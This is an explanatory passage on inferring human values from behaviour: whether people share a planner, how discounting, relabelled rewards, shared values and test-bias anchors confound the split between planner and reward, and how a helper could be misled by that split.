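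Hunger is a good test of whether a person uses the same planner in different contexts. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, gave 50 people choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, once after eating and once after a ten-hour fast. Fasting shortened the delay at which food lost half its value, from 35 days to 3. This could be a change in the reward, since hungry people want food more. But the delay for song downloads also fell, from about 40 days to 12, and songs don't relieve hunger, so a change in the planner is more likely. By contrast, March, Ting and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, found that hunger changed 70 people's choices between foods, but not their choices about delayed book coupons or about sharing money with a charity.

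The claim about personal settings is weaker than the claim that everyone has the same planner, and easier to believe. A common formula for how delay reduces the value of a reward is

V = A / (1 + kt)

where A is the amount, t is the delay in days, and k is the person's own rate of impatience. The formula can fail. According to *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, many people show no impatience about health, or even prefer to have the better outcome later, which no positive k allows. But a formula with enough settings could fit anyone, and would then be another look-up table.

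The four claims are largely independent. If stress made everyone impatient to the same degree, people would share a planner with each other, but each person's planner would change with context. An observer could also make stress an input to D and say that the planner had never changed, and could do the same with any other difference in behaviour.

### Patient about money, impatient about food

Suppose Ben would rather have $20 in 30 days than $12 now, but would rather have six chocolate bars now than ten in 30 days. In both cases he can have 60% of the later amount at once. A discount rate of k = 0.01 fits his choice about money, because it makes the later $20 worth about $15.40 today. At the same rate, the ten later bars would be worth 7.7 bars today, so he would wait for them. A rate of 0.1 could explain why he doesn't, because it makes them worth only 2.5 bars today.

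Ben is not unusual. *Delay discounting of different outcomes* (Odum, Becker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that measured impatience about money and other things. In 98% of the comparisons that used the discount rate k, people were more impatient about the other things.

Perhaps Ben has two planners, one for money and one for food. This fits his choices but predicts nothing about a new kind of good, such as pens, because he might use either planner or a third with any rate.

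Or perhaps he has one planner that takes the kind of good as an input. This differs from the previous explanation only if the planner sets the rates by a rule, rather than listing one for each good. Suppose that, compared with their rate for money, everyone's rate is ten times as high for food and three times as high for pens. Ben's rate for pens should then be 0.03, and he should narrowly prefer six pens now to ten in 30 days. Such a rule also predicts that the people who are most impatient about money will be the most impatient about everything else. Odum and colleagues found that this is only partly true. Of 86 correlations between impatience about money and about another good, 83 were positive, but the average was 0.35. Measurement error is unlikely to be the main reason the average is so low, since people who retake the test a week later get similar results.

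A better rule might use some feature of the goods. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* (Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer, 2024) describes an experiment in which people rated how tempting they found beer, candy and chips. They were more impatient for the ones they found more tempting. With a rule like this, we could predict Ben's impatience for a new good by asking him how tempting he finds it.

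The third possibility is that Ben has one planner, with k = 0.01 for everything, but two rewards. If a chocolate bar in 30 days gives him about a third of the reward of one today, ten later bars are again worth about 2.5 of today's. Odum and colleagues propose that this might happen because people expect to want a food less in the future, or because the food may lose its worth, for instance by spoiling. Strictly, spoilage belongs to the world model, because it changes what waiting leads to. On this account, Ben should be as patient about pens as about money, provided he will still want pens next month and the pens will still work.

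One result from Thailand fits this account well. During a period of economic instability, Thai people were less impatient about 100 kg of rice than about 2,000 baht. Rice keeps, and inflation was reducing the value of the money. A rule that people are always more impatient about food would have predicted the opposite. But the results for pens in *Hoarders Only Discount Consumables and Are More Patient for Money* are a problem for the account. People with a strong tendency to hoard were more patient than others about money, but less patient about snacks and pens. They were even less patient about pens than about snacks, although pens don't spoil. Hoarders may get an extra reward from owning things soon, but if we can add a new reward whenever a prediction fails, the single planner predicts no more than the look-up table did.

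### How far prediction can replace a definition

An observer can test a planner by fitting it to some people and tasks and checking how well it predicts others, which requires no formal definition of sameness. A look-up table fails this test because it has either no entry for a new situation or an arbitrary one. In practical terms, two groups share a planner for some range of tasks if a single planner fitted to both predicts their new choices as well as separate planners would. If it predicts them less well, the difference in accuracy shows how much the groups differ.

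New people also have new rewards, so the observer has to estimate each person's reward from some of their choices before predicting the rest. A flexible enough reward can make up for a wrong planner. The results also depend on what the observer chooses to predict. The hoarders and the other participants had similar rates of impatience overall, so a test that ignored the kind of good could easily have missed the difference between them.

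Even perfect predictions about new people cannot distinguish a planner from its negation, because the negated planner behaves the same way when every reward is also reversed. Ben's case has the same problem. If the reward from a chocolate bar after t days is (1 + 0.01t)/(1 + 0.1t) of what it is today, the account with one discount rate and a falling reward gives the same predictions at every delay as the account with a separate rate for food. But a helper who thought the higher rate for food was a bias would order Ben ten bars for next month, while one who thought he would want chocolate less by then would buy him six today.

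A program can predict an agent's actions better while inferring its rewards less accurately. In one of the simulations by Shah and colleagues, a program watched an agent that planned perfectly, and learned its planner and rewards together from scratch. It predicted 72.4% of the agent's actions in new mazes, more than any other version of the program, but planning perfectly for the rewards it inferred would have earned only 2.6% of the available reward. A version that started from a nearly optimal planner predicted 63.6% of the actions, but planning perfectly for the rewards it inferred would have earned 88.5% of the available reward.

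## Which wrong decompositions a fixed planner excludes

An observer who assumes that everyone has the same planner can compare different people in the same setting, such as Ana and Ben at one kiosk, or the same person as the world changes, such as Ana walking to the bakery before and after a street closes. Ana's reward stays the same after the closure if she still wants a pastry. The two kinds of evidence exclude different degenerate planner-reward pairs, and at least one wrong decomposition fits both.

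| Decomposition | Many people in one world | One person with a fixed reward in many worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | fails | fits |
| Greedy planner, policy as reward | fits | fails |
| Negated greedy pair | fits | fails |
| One-step planner, long-run value as reward | fits | fails |
| Sensible pair with planner and reward both negated | fits | fits |

### Different people in the same world

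The indifferent planner returns the same policy for every reward. If Ana takes the doughnut and Ben takes the apple at the same kiosk, a deterministic planner of this kind cannot have produced both choices, so their two choices exclude it. A planner that chose by coin toss, whatever the reward, could explain one visit each. But if Ana took the doughnut on ten visits and Ben took the apple on ten, the coin would produce that record about once in a million tries.

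This argument requires the world model w to be the same for Ana and Ben. If w describes the kiosk as each of them imagines it, no two people have quite the same w, and an indifferent planner could produce one response for Ana's version and another for Ben's. The observer therefore has to assume that small differences in w do not completely change how people plan. Shah and colleagues assume something similar when they require the same planning only in "sufficiently similar" environments.

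The people also have to differ in what they value. If every customer pays before leaving, a planner with a fixed habit of paying still fits, even if it uses the reward when choosing a snack. A value that everyone shares can end up in the planner this way.

### The same wants in a changed world

Adding people does not exclude the greedy pair, in which everyone wants to do whatever they do. The same greedy planner fits Ana, Ben and a million others, because each new person only requires one more reward.

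Changing the environment is more effective. Suppose Ana is at a junction on her way to the bakery, which is two blocks away by High Street and four by Mill Lane. Reaching the bakery is worth 10 to her and each block she walks subtracts 1, so High Street gives a total of 8 and Mill Lane gives 6. She takes High Street. The next day she knows that roadworks have closed the second block of High Street. If she went that way, she would have to walk one block, turn back and take Mill Lane, which makes six blocks and a total of 4, so she takes Mill Lane from the start.

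At the junction, both turnings are still open and each leads to the same first block as before. The greedy planner considers only the next step, so with a fixed reward it would choose the same street on both days. The negated greedy pair fails too, because its planner doesn't look ahead either. A planner that looks ahead explains both choices with one reward.

All of this depends on keeping Ana's reward fixed. Otherwise the observer could say that she wanted High Street on Monday and Mill Lane on Tuesday. In Shah and colleagues' general problem, each world has its own unknown reward, so the greedy pair would still fit every policy. Requiring the planner to be simple does not exclude this pair, since few planners are simpler than the greedy one.

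The observer could also count the roadworks as part of the state. The junction with High Street open and the junction with it closed would then be two states in one larger world, and the reward could differ between them. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem works this way. The policy already covers every state the person might face, so there is no second world to compare. To exclude the greedy pair, the observer has to assume that Ana's reward doesn't depend on the roadworks, because she cares about pastries and walking but not about the condition of a distant block. This is an assumption about what she wants, although a fairly mild one.

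Economists use the same kind of assumption, called an exclusion restriction, to measure how much people care about the future. They look for something that changes the future consequences of an action but not its immediate reward. As *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains, people who do not respond to it are probably short-sighted, and a stronger response suggests more concern for the future. Judith Chevalier and Austan Goolsbee applied this idea to students buying textbooks. A student who plans ahead should pay less for a book if a new edition is about to ruin its resale value. The two economists found strong evidence that students do plan ahead.

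A lack of response is harder to interpret. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that not responding to a change proves short-sightedness only if the change would have mattered to someone who looked ahead. If Ana had kept to High Street despite the roadworks, she might have been short-sighted, or she might have enjoyed walking enough not to mind the detour.

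### Trading depth for reward

The greedy pair looks absurd because its reward only copies the behaviour. A more believable one-step planner uses the long-run value of each action as its immediate reward. At the junction, Ana would get 8 for turning into High Street and 6 for turning into Mill Lane, so she would make the same choice as the far-sighted Ana, who adds up the whole route. In general, a one-step planner with reward r′(s, a) = Q(s, a), where Q is the long-run value in the Boltzmann formula, behaves the same as the far-sighted planner in every state.

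The frequencies of the choices match as well. If both versions of Ana are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each takes High Street about 88% of the time. An observer could not tell from any record of her walks in that one world whether she is far-sighted and loves pastries or is short-sighted and happens to like High Street.

An observer can choose any depth of planning in between. Let γ′ be the new planner's discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The reward that leaves every choice unchanged is

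r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ′ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the states s′ that might follow and max takes the best action a′ in each. With γ′ = 0 this is the one-step planner. With γ′ = 0.5, the rewards at the junction are 3.5 for High Street and 2.5 for Mill Lane. Economists have known since the 1990s that choices do not identify the discount factor unless the researcher restricts the rewards or what the actions can lead to.

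A helper who wrongly accepts the one-step account could harm Ana by planning ahead for her, as a helper should. The helper would count each block towards the bakery as rewarding in itself. The two blocks of High Street are worth 8 and 9, a total of 17, while the four blocks of Mill Lane are worth 6, 7, 8 and 9, a total of 30. The helper would therefore send Ana the long way round, and with no time limit would have her walk up and down for ever.

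Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this result for planners unaffected by *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus when a person enters a state and takes it back, adjusted for delay, when they leave. Boltzmann-rational planners are unaffected because the bonuses cancel over any route. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor for such a planner, the inferred reward can have different best policies from the true reward in any world where actions affect what happens next.

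The roadworks also reveal this mistake if the reward stays fixed. They reduce the long-run value of entering High Street from 8 to 4, but the one-step planner's reward for entering it is still 8.

### Relabelled rewards

No change of people or world excludes the negated version of a sensible pair. The double negation in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* still works when the planner has the world model as a second input and the observer reverses everyone's reward. For each person i,

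−D(wᵢ, −rᵢ) = D(wᵢ, rᵢ) = πᵢ

Shah and colleagues recognise that their own assumption of a fixed planner leaves this problem unsolved.

The only property of the minus sign that this argument uses is that it can be undone. The argument therefore extends to any *relabelling* f, a one-to-one replacement of every reward by another. Give each person the reward f(rᵢ), and define a new planner that undoes the relabelling before it plans:

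D′(w, r) = D(w, f⁻¹(r))

Then, for every person,

D′(wᵢ, f(rᵢ)) = D(wᵢ, f⁻¹(f(rᵢ))) = D(wᵢ, rᵢ) = πᵢ

Everyone shares the new planner, just as they shared the old one, and it gives the right policy in every world, including worlds nobody has visited yet. More data of the same kind therefore cannot exclude it.

Suppose the kiosk lists doughnuts, apples and pretzels in that order. A relabelling could move each snack's value to the next snack on the list, and the pretzel's value to the doughnut. Ana, who takes the doughnut, would then want the apple, and Ben, who takes the apple, would want the pretzel. Their shared planner would always take the snack just before the one they wanted most. With ten snacks there are 3,628,800 ways to rearrange the values, including leaving them unchanged, and each can be paired with a planner that fits every customer's choices.

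A relabelling can also apply in some states but not others. Armstrong (2017), in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

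Watching a hundred such agents would not identify their shared planner, even if some started with the first button and others with the second, because three combinations of planner and rewards would each predict every press. The planner could always maximise, with rewards that change at the switch. It could maximise before the switch and minimise after it, with rewards that never change. Or it could minimise before the switch and maximise after it, again with rewards that never change.

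A commenter in an online discussion of how a machine might translate human values into its own concepts wrote almost the same equation as the general formula, with f as the translation, and noted that a model of human irrationality could always absorb it. The example was a person who approves of a security video showing a diamond that a machine has stolen. The person may want the video to show a diamond, or may want the diamond itself and have a planner that relies too much on videos.

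The trade between depth and reward is also a relabelling, but it differs from one world to the next. It turns Ana's reward for entering High Street into 8 in the original world, and would have to turn the same reward into 4 after the roadworks. Requiring the reward to be the same in every world excludes such relabellings. If an observer knew how everyone would behave in every world, and if different rewards always led to different behaviour somewhere, the remaining relabellings would be exactly those that are the same in all worlds.

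A relabelling cannot replace two different rewards with the same one, because the new planner would then produce the same behaviour for both. If Ana and Ben consistently behave differently in the same world, any planner they share must have received different rewards. An observer can therefore conclude that they want different things without knowing what either of them wants.

### What simplicity adds

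Most relabellings are arbitrary. In the look-up table, for example, the rewards could be meaningless code words, each with its own entry in the planner. A preference for short descriptions rules out most of these relabellings.

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the planner, 50 bits to describe one person's reward, and 5,000 bits to list one person's policy state by state. For 100 people, the planner and rewards take 1,000 + 100 × 50 = 6,000 bits, while listing the policies takes 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 bits. Each additional person widens the gap by 4,950 bits. The greedy pair is no shorter than the list if its rewards just encode the policies.

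A more compact list could be almost as short as the sensible description. Its planner would store the real planner and all 100 real rewards, and each person's official reward would be a number from 1 to 100. The total would be 6,000 bits plus a few instructions, but the official rewards would contain no information about what anyone wants. This is Mindermann and Armstrong's argument again, with 100 policies instead of one. Total length alone therefore doesn't exclude such a list.

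For a 101st person, the sensible planner needs only a new 50-bit reward, but the numbered list has no entry for them, so someone would have to rewrite the planner that uses it. Rohin Shah proposed a similar test in a comment on Armstrong's post. He suggested learning one planner from several tasks, keeping it fixed, and measuring how complex a reward it needs for a task it has not seen. A better planner would need simpler rewards. The greedy planner does badly on this test because its reward for a newcomer has to contain the whole policy, which would take about 1,050 bits even if the reward included a compressed copy of the real planner.

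Shah proposed this because a bias, unlike an unusual preference, shows up in many situations with very different rewards. Of the five pairs in Armstrong's post, he thought only the sensible one and its negation were likely to pass. He was less confident about a person's whole life, which is not divided into tasks. Assuming that people plan in a hierarchy of goals and subgoals might supply the separate tasks, but he found this unsatisfying and called it a hack.

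A fixed planner does not exclude negation, because negation adds only a few bits to the planner and adds them only once, however many people are observed. Suppose it adds three bits. Under the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the original. They are still 8 to 1 after a million people, because the negated rewards take no more bits to describe than the original ones. Even this small advantage depends on the programming language, and in some languages the odds would favour the minimiser.

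Exceptions for individuals take many more bits to specify. To reverse Ana's reward and nobody else's, the planner would have to store her reward to recognise it. That takes about 50 bits, which makes the odds roughly a quadrillion to one against. A preference for simplicity therefore leaves mainly relabellings that follow a general rule. If we studied 100 people separately, and each could be either a maximiser or a minimiser, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider. With a simple shared planner there are only two, so an observer who learned which one person was would know it for all of them.

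### When a relabelling is harmless

Physicists often relabel quantities without changing their predictions. Electrons have negative charge only because of an eighteenth-century convention. If everyone reversed the sign of every charge, the force between any two charges would stay the same, because it depends on their product, and every circuit would work as before. Similarly, someone could record a falling ball's distance below the top of a tower instead of its height above the ground. The equation would change sign but give the same landing time.

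The relabelling also leaves predictions about people unchanged, because the planner undoes it. But a helper uses Ana's reward without her planner, so nothing undoes the relabelling. In the three-snack example, a helper who used the relabelled rewards would bring Ana an apple and Ben a pretzel.

Some relabellings, such as doubling every reward, would not mislead even a helper. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which others are safe when the observer has unlimited data from one world. They put two rewards in the same class if both have the same best policies or, on a stricter version, rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the assumed planner could have produced the behaviour, and would have led to the right class if it were correct. Then the observer is certain to infer a reward in the right class only if the real planner is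 the assumed one applied to altered rewards, and the alteration never moves a reward out of its class.

On the stricter version, Skalse and Abate proved that only three kinds of alteration, alone or combined, are safe: multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Some of this ambiguity would remain even if the planner were known, because *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour then determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Negation and the rearrangement of snacks are not among the safe alterations, so a helper needs some other reason to reject those two.

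Shah suggested assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational on simple tasks. At the kiosk, this would exclude the minimiser and probably the planner that always takes the snack before the one it wants. It would be much less effective at excluding a relabelling that added a mild wish for exercise to everyone's reward and had the planner subtract it, because that planner would still be close to rational.

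## Values that everyone shares

The method assigns to the planner whatever stays constant while people and their rewards vary. But nearly everyone wants to stay alive, avoid pain and have enough to eat, so the method will wrongly assign these shared wants to the planner too. More data won't correct the mistake, because each new person who avoids pain makes the avoidance look more like part of the planner.

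### How a dislike of injury becomes a bias

Suppose Ana values an evening of music at 3 and an evening of sport at 1, while Ben values music at 1 and sport at 3. Both value an injury at −5. On Friday they can go to a concert or play football on a dry pitch where nobody gets hurt. Ana goes to the concert and Ben plays football. By Saturday the pitch has frozen, and everyone who plays will get hurt. Football is now worth 3 − 5 = −2 to Ben, so he joins Ana at the concert.

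The same choices follow if neither of them minds injury but they share a planner that subtracts 5 from any option that leads to injury before comparing the options. Their rewards then contain only music and sport. The totals are the same as before, so the two accounts make the same predictions in every other situation too. If the pitch is only partly frozen and the chance of injury is q, both predict that Ben will play when 3 − 5q is more than 1, that is, when q is below 0.4. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, both predict that he will choose the concert on about 95% of frozen Saturdays.

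A helper who accepts the second account will try to correct for the supposed bias. Without the subtraction, the frozen match is worth 3 to Ben and the concert 1, so the helper signs him up for the match. If Ben does mind injury, he ends up with −2 instead of 1. He would probably object, but a planner biased against injury would also make him object, so the helper could dismiss his objection as another effect of the bias. Ana is unharmed only because she prefers music anyway.

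Let vᵢ be the personal part of person i's reward and s the shared part, which here is −5 for injury and 0 for everything else. If D is the real planner, then D′(w, v) = D(w, v + s) produces everyone's behaviour from the personal parts alone. Assuming a fixed planner does not rule out this relabelling. Most such relabellings are arbitrary, but this one follows directly from the rule that whatever is constant belongs to the planner.

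The shared part can also be divided between people's values and the planner in any proportion. Perhaps everyone values injury at −3 and the planner subtracts another 2, or everyone slightly enjoys injury, at +2, and the planner subtracts 7.

People don't have to share a value exactly for an observer to attribute it to the planner. Suppose injury has a reward of −4 for some people, −5 for others and −6 for the rest. If the observer attributes the average, −5, to the planner, the remaining rewards are +1, 0 and −1, so the people who mind injury less than average appear to enjoy it. If the observer attributes only the shared −4 to the planner, the remaining rewards are 0, −1 and −2, which are less absurd but still leave out most of people's aversion to injury.

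### Shared or personal, value or bias

Invariance separates what people share from what is personal to each of them. A helper needs to separate values from biases, which is a different distinction because people can share values as well as biases.

| | Value | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | Everyone dislikes injury. Invariance puts this in the planner, which is wrong. | Everyone underestimates how long tasks take. Invariance puts this in the planner, which is right. |
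| **Personal** | Ana loves music. Invariance puts this in the reward, which is right. | Cara overrates her luck. Invariance puts this in the reward, which is wrong. |

The method would sort everything correctly if all values were personal and all biases were shared.

If only one person has a bias, the observer can mistake it for a preference. For example, Cara buys a $2 lottery ticket every week. Each ticket has one chance in 1,000 of winning $1,000, so on average it pays back $1, but Cara thinks her chance is one in 100, which would make the ticket worth $10. Everyone else judges the odds correctly, so the shared planner does too. The observer can then explain Cara's purchases only by supposing that she gets at least $1 of enjoyment from each ticket, and a helper who believed this would keep supplying her with tickets.

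Shah and colleagues suggest that their work could be extended to learn a range of likely planners instead of a single one, which might accommodate someone like Cara. But if planners can differ, Cara's purchases might come from an unusual planner or an unusual reward. Her behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which, so the observer faces the original problem again in her case.

What counts as shared also depends on what the observer varies. Someone who watched only Ana, in a thousand different situations, would find her love of music constant and might assign it to her planner. Watching Ben as well would correct this mistake but not the one about injury, because Ben dislikes injury too.

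Even people find some common tendencies hard to classify as biases or values. In the interview with Filan, Shah imagined a camera that follows someone through daily life and records them eating cake. He thought an observer should not conclude that the person doesn't care about their health, because people have a bias towards the short term. Filan replied that someone can care about living a long time and still eat some cake, and that the camera would also record the person putting on a seatbelt. Shah answered that an observer who assumed people were optimal would then reach the odd conclusion that people want to avoid violent accidents but "don't mind dying of whatever it is that cake causes". Eating cake would be about equally common whether it came from a bias or a value, so its constancy is no evidence either way.

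Simulations can easily miss this problem. Shah told Filan that the rewards in his own experiments were "pretty symmetric", so pursuing a random one would earn about zero on average. Simulated agents with rewards like these share few values that could be mistaken for part of the planner.

### Why the shortest description doesn't help

A preference for short descriptions seems at first to favour the wrong account, in which the values everyone shares are part of the planner. In the earlier example, the planner took 1,000 bits to describe and each of 100 people had a reward of 50 bits. Suppose the values they all share take another 200 bits. Writing these in every reward gives a total of 1,000 + 100 × 250 = 26,000 bits. Storing them once in the planner gives 1,200 + 100 × 50 = 6,200 bits.

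But the observer could also store the shared values once, in a common starting point for rewards, and describe each person by how they differ from it. That takes 1,000 + 200 + 100 × 50 = 6,200 bits, the same as before. The two descriptions can even be the same program, which adds the shared values to Ben's personal ones and works out what to do given the total. The descriptions then differ only in whether "Ben's reward" means the number before the addition or after it. Occam's razor compares programs, so it can't choose between these two meanings.

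Shah's test prefers the planner that needs the simplest rewards for a new case, so it can wrongly favour a planner with shared values built in. Shah designed the test to recognise biases by how often they recur, but shared values recur just as often. If the planner already avoids injury, hunger and death, a newcomer's rewards take only 50 bits to specify. If it doesn't, they take 250, unless the test leaves a common starting point for rewards out of the count.

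### The same ambiguity in test scores

Psychologists who design tests have studied a very similar problem for decades. In the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P(correct) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Someone with an ability of 2 has about a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1. If we add 1 to everyone's ability and to every question's difficulty, all the chances stay the same. People's answers can therefore identify the relative difficulties of questions, but not the difficulty of a single question. For this reason, *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2015) looks for bias in the relative difficulties of pairs of questions.

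The constant is harmless within one group, where only relative ability matters, but it causes trouble when testers compare groups. A question shows *differential item functioning* if people with the same ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. Suppose a maths test uses difficult English throughout, which makes every question 0.5 harder for recent immigrants. The answers could be explained equally well by fair questions and immigrants who are 0.5 worse at maths.

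*The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests* (2021) explains why the model cannot detect a bias like this. The model estimates each person's ability so that the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. If only two questions in twenty used difficult English, the immigrants would do worse than expected on those two and slightly better than expected on the rest. They cannot do worse than expected on all twenty, because the estimate of their ability would fall until the totals matched. In 1987 the psychologist Fritz Drasgow reported that two American college admission tests showed no overall bias against women or minorities. Several readers of a draft suspected that his method would have made the groups match whether or not the tests were fair.

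The usual remedy is an *anchor*, a question that the testers assume works the same way in both groups. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. In its example, three of five questions are fair and the other two favour one group, by 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows how much each question seems to favour that group under two choices of anchor.

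| | Anchor: a fair question | Anchor: question 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Question 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Question 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Change in the group's estimated ability | none | +0.8 |

Both columns predict exactly the same answers. With the wrong anchor, the group looks more able than it is and the three fair questions look biased against it. As a later note to Luppescu's *Real and Artifical DIF Detection Examined* points out, the reference point determines which question has the largest apparent bias. It is question 5 in one column and the three fair questions in the other, so the rule of thumb that the question with the largest apparent bias is the one with a real bias gives a different result in each column.

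Testers who have no trusted anchor need some other assumption. In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) choose the solution with the smallest sum of absolute biases. When all the questions distinguish equally well between strong and weak candidates, this gives the right answer if more than half the questions are fair. Assuming that most questions are fair is often sensible in education, where testers expect a few bad questions, which they can revise or remove.

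For shared values, the corresponding rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose 990 people in 1,000 mind injury at −5 and the other 10 don't mind it at all. If we choose the version in which people's rewards for injury add up to the smallest total, ignoring signs, we assign the whole −5 to the planner. In that version, the 990 are indifferent to injury and the 10 enjoy it at +5, so the total is 50 instead of 4,950. The rule works for tests because bias is rare there, whereas shared values are common by definition. We could minimise the planner's adjustments instead, which would correctly keep the dislike of injury in people's rewards, but we can't tell from the behaviour which of the two to minimise.

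An anchor for people would be a choice where the observer already knew what they wanted, as in experiments that give people a goal. Without an anchor, the observer can still learn from comparisons, as Bechger and Maris do with pairs of questions. If the observer is unsure only how much of the common part to put in the planner, music is worth 2 more to Ana than to Ben however much goes there. The method can therefore show how people's wants differ without settling what they all want.

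### Economists who hold tastes fixed

The constant part could be people's values rather than their planner. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that tastes are constant. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are there every year and are the same for everyone. They argue that if two people behave differently, an economist should look for differences in prices, incomes or skills, and never settle for the explanation that the two like different things.

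Stigler and Becker use music as an example. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they tend to want. Stigler and Becker suggest an explanation that doesn't require a change in taste. Listening builds skill, so an hour of music produces more appreciation than it used to, and people seek more appreciation because it takes less time to get. Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use reduces how much euphoria a dose produces. A user who wants nearly as much euphoria even when it takes more heroin to get will take more to make up for it.

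We can describe Ana and Ben this way too. Perhaps they both want enjoyment and dislike injury to the same degree. Ana had ten years of violin lessons, so an evening of music gives her 3 units of enjoyment but gives Ben, who grew up playing football, only 1. This account fits their choices as well as the others do, but it holds both the reward and the planner constant and varies only what each person's actions lead to. The advice for a helper also differs. If Ben lacks only skill, music lessons may make concerts worth 3 units to him, but if he has no taste for music, the lessons may be wasted. Here, at least, the helper can find out by having Ben try a few lessons.

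Stigler and Becker say that their thesis that tastes are constant can't be proved directly, and that economists should choose between it and the opposing view by asking which gives more useful results. Their main complaint about differences in taste is that they can be used to explain anything. That complaint is fair, but a researcher who can suppose that people have unmeasured skills has nearly as much freedom.

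Stigler and Becker also reject the idea that people care less about the future just because it is the future. They think this assumption has not helped explain any significant behaviour, and that a consistent belief in stable tastes implies a discount rate of zero. Earlier sections of this reference treated impatience as part of the planner, whereas Stigler and Becker discuss it as a supposed taste they would rather do without. Finding that everyone is impatient would not resolve this disagreement, which is about where impatience belongs.

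### Could a planner be too general to contain values?

A defender of the method might say that values are about particular things, such as injury and music, while a planner is a general procedure that applies to anything. The observer could then rule out planners that refer to particular things. To test whether a planner does, we can swap two outcomes, such as injury and getting wet, everywhere in the world model and the reward. A general planner will then treat getting wet exactly as it treated injury before. The planner with a built-in aversion to injury fails this test, because it still subtracts 5 for injury even though the person now minds getting wet instead.

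This excludes the frozen-pitch mistake without requiring the observer to know what anyone wants. The minimiser still passes, because it is perfectly general. But human biases are often about particular things too. Monkeys learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers, and the same may well be true of people. Someone who runs from a harmless grass snake, and wishes they didn't, has a bias that a general planner cannot contain. The observer would have to put the bias in the reward, and a helper would then keep the person away from grass snakes instead of helping them get over the fear. Rules of thumb that people use for only one kind of task raise the same problem.

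Some values, however, are quite general. Many people resent being pushed into a situation they would have accepted if they had reached it by themselves, whatever the situation is. People also often care more about whether things are getting better than about how good they are. Suppose Ana can have five years worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, or the same five years in reverse order. If she would give something up to have the improving years, the general rule behind her choice passes the swapping test, so the observer may assign it to the planner. A helper who corrected for it would tell her that the order doesn't matter. Some people would agree with the helper, but Ana may value improvement itself.

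Even the dislike of injury can reappear in the planner in a more general form. An injury reduces what a person can do afterwards, so a planner that avoided anything with that effect would keep Ben off the ice without any specific reference to injury. Its predictions would sometimes differ from those of a specific dislike of injury, for instance if Ben could accept an injury that kept all his options open. But to tell the two apart, an observer would have to think of such cases and find people in them.

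### Looking for a contrast

If a shared value is invisible because it is always present, the observer might look for situations where it has no effect. For example, the risk of injury doesn't affect how people play chess or choose between soups. The observer could learn the planner from choices like these, keep it fixed, and attribute to the reward whatever changes when injury becomes possible. This gives the right answer for Ben. However, a planner that avoids injury fits the safe choices equally well, because it differs from the learned planner only when somebody might get hurt. The observer rejects it by adopting a rule that attributes any new behavior to the reward.

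That rule fails when danger also changes how people plan. In a burning building, people often head for the door they came in by, even if another exit is closer. An observer who had learned the planner from safe choices, such as which soup to eat, would mistake this change in planning for a preference for that door.

*The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests* proposes a similar remedy for test scores: judging one set of questions against a wider set. The data came from 1,604 Australian students who took a reasoning test with a verbal and a nonverbal half. On the Rasch model's scale, boys were ahead by 0.255 on the nonverbal half and girls by 0.095 on the verbal half. If either half had been the only test, its gap would have looked like a difference in ability. Relative to the whole test, boys did better than expected on the nonverbal half and girls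 on the verbal half. This shows that the halves work differently for boys and girls, but not whether either half is biased, since boys and girls might really differ in the two skills. Comparing people's behavior across contexts has the same limit. It can show that something changes when injury becomes possible, but the observer still has to decide what changed.

Some values are also present in every context. Almost every action takes time and effort, and people who take part in experiments always want to stay alive. A planner learned in the laboratory may therefore include a dislike of effort, and changing the context will not reveal it.

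A more informative experiment would remove the danger and change nothing else. Suppose Ben gets padding that makes injury impossible, and he knows that it works. If he still refuses to play on the frozen pitch, avoiding injury cannot be his only reason. He may be refusing out of habit, or because he dislikes feeling frightened. If he plays, the result doesn't rule out a planner that subtracts 5 only for real injuries, because that planner would also let him play.

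Other species might offer a contrast, as the Moon does for anyone who thinks gravitational acceleration is 9.8 m/s² everywhere. We would need a species with our planner and different values. Worker honeybees seem to value their own survival much less than we do, since stinging a person usually kills them, but we wouldn't expect them to plan as people do. Our closer relatives plan more like us, but they also share more of our dislikes. If a chimpanzee and a person behaved differently, the observer would again have to work out whether the planner or the reward differed.

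An engineer can choose an artificial agent's reward, but the agent would also need to run the human planner, which is what the observer is trying to find. A system trained to imitate people would avoid this difficulty, but it would probably copy their shared values along with their biases.

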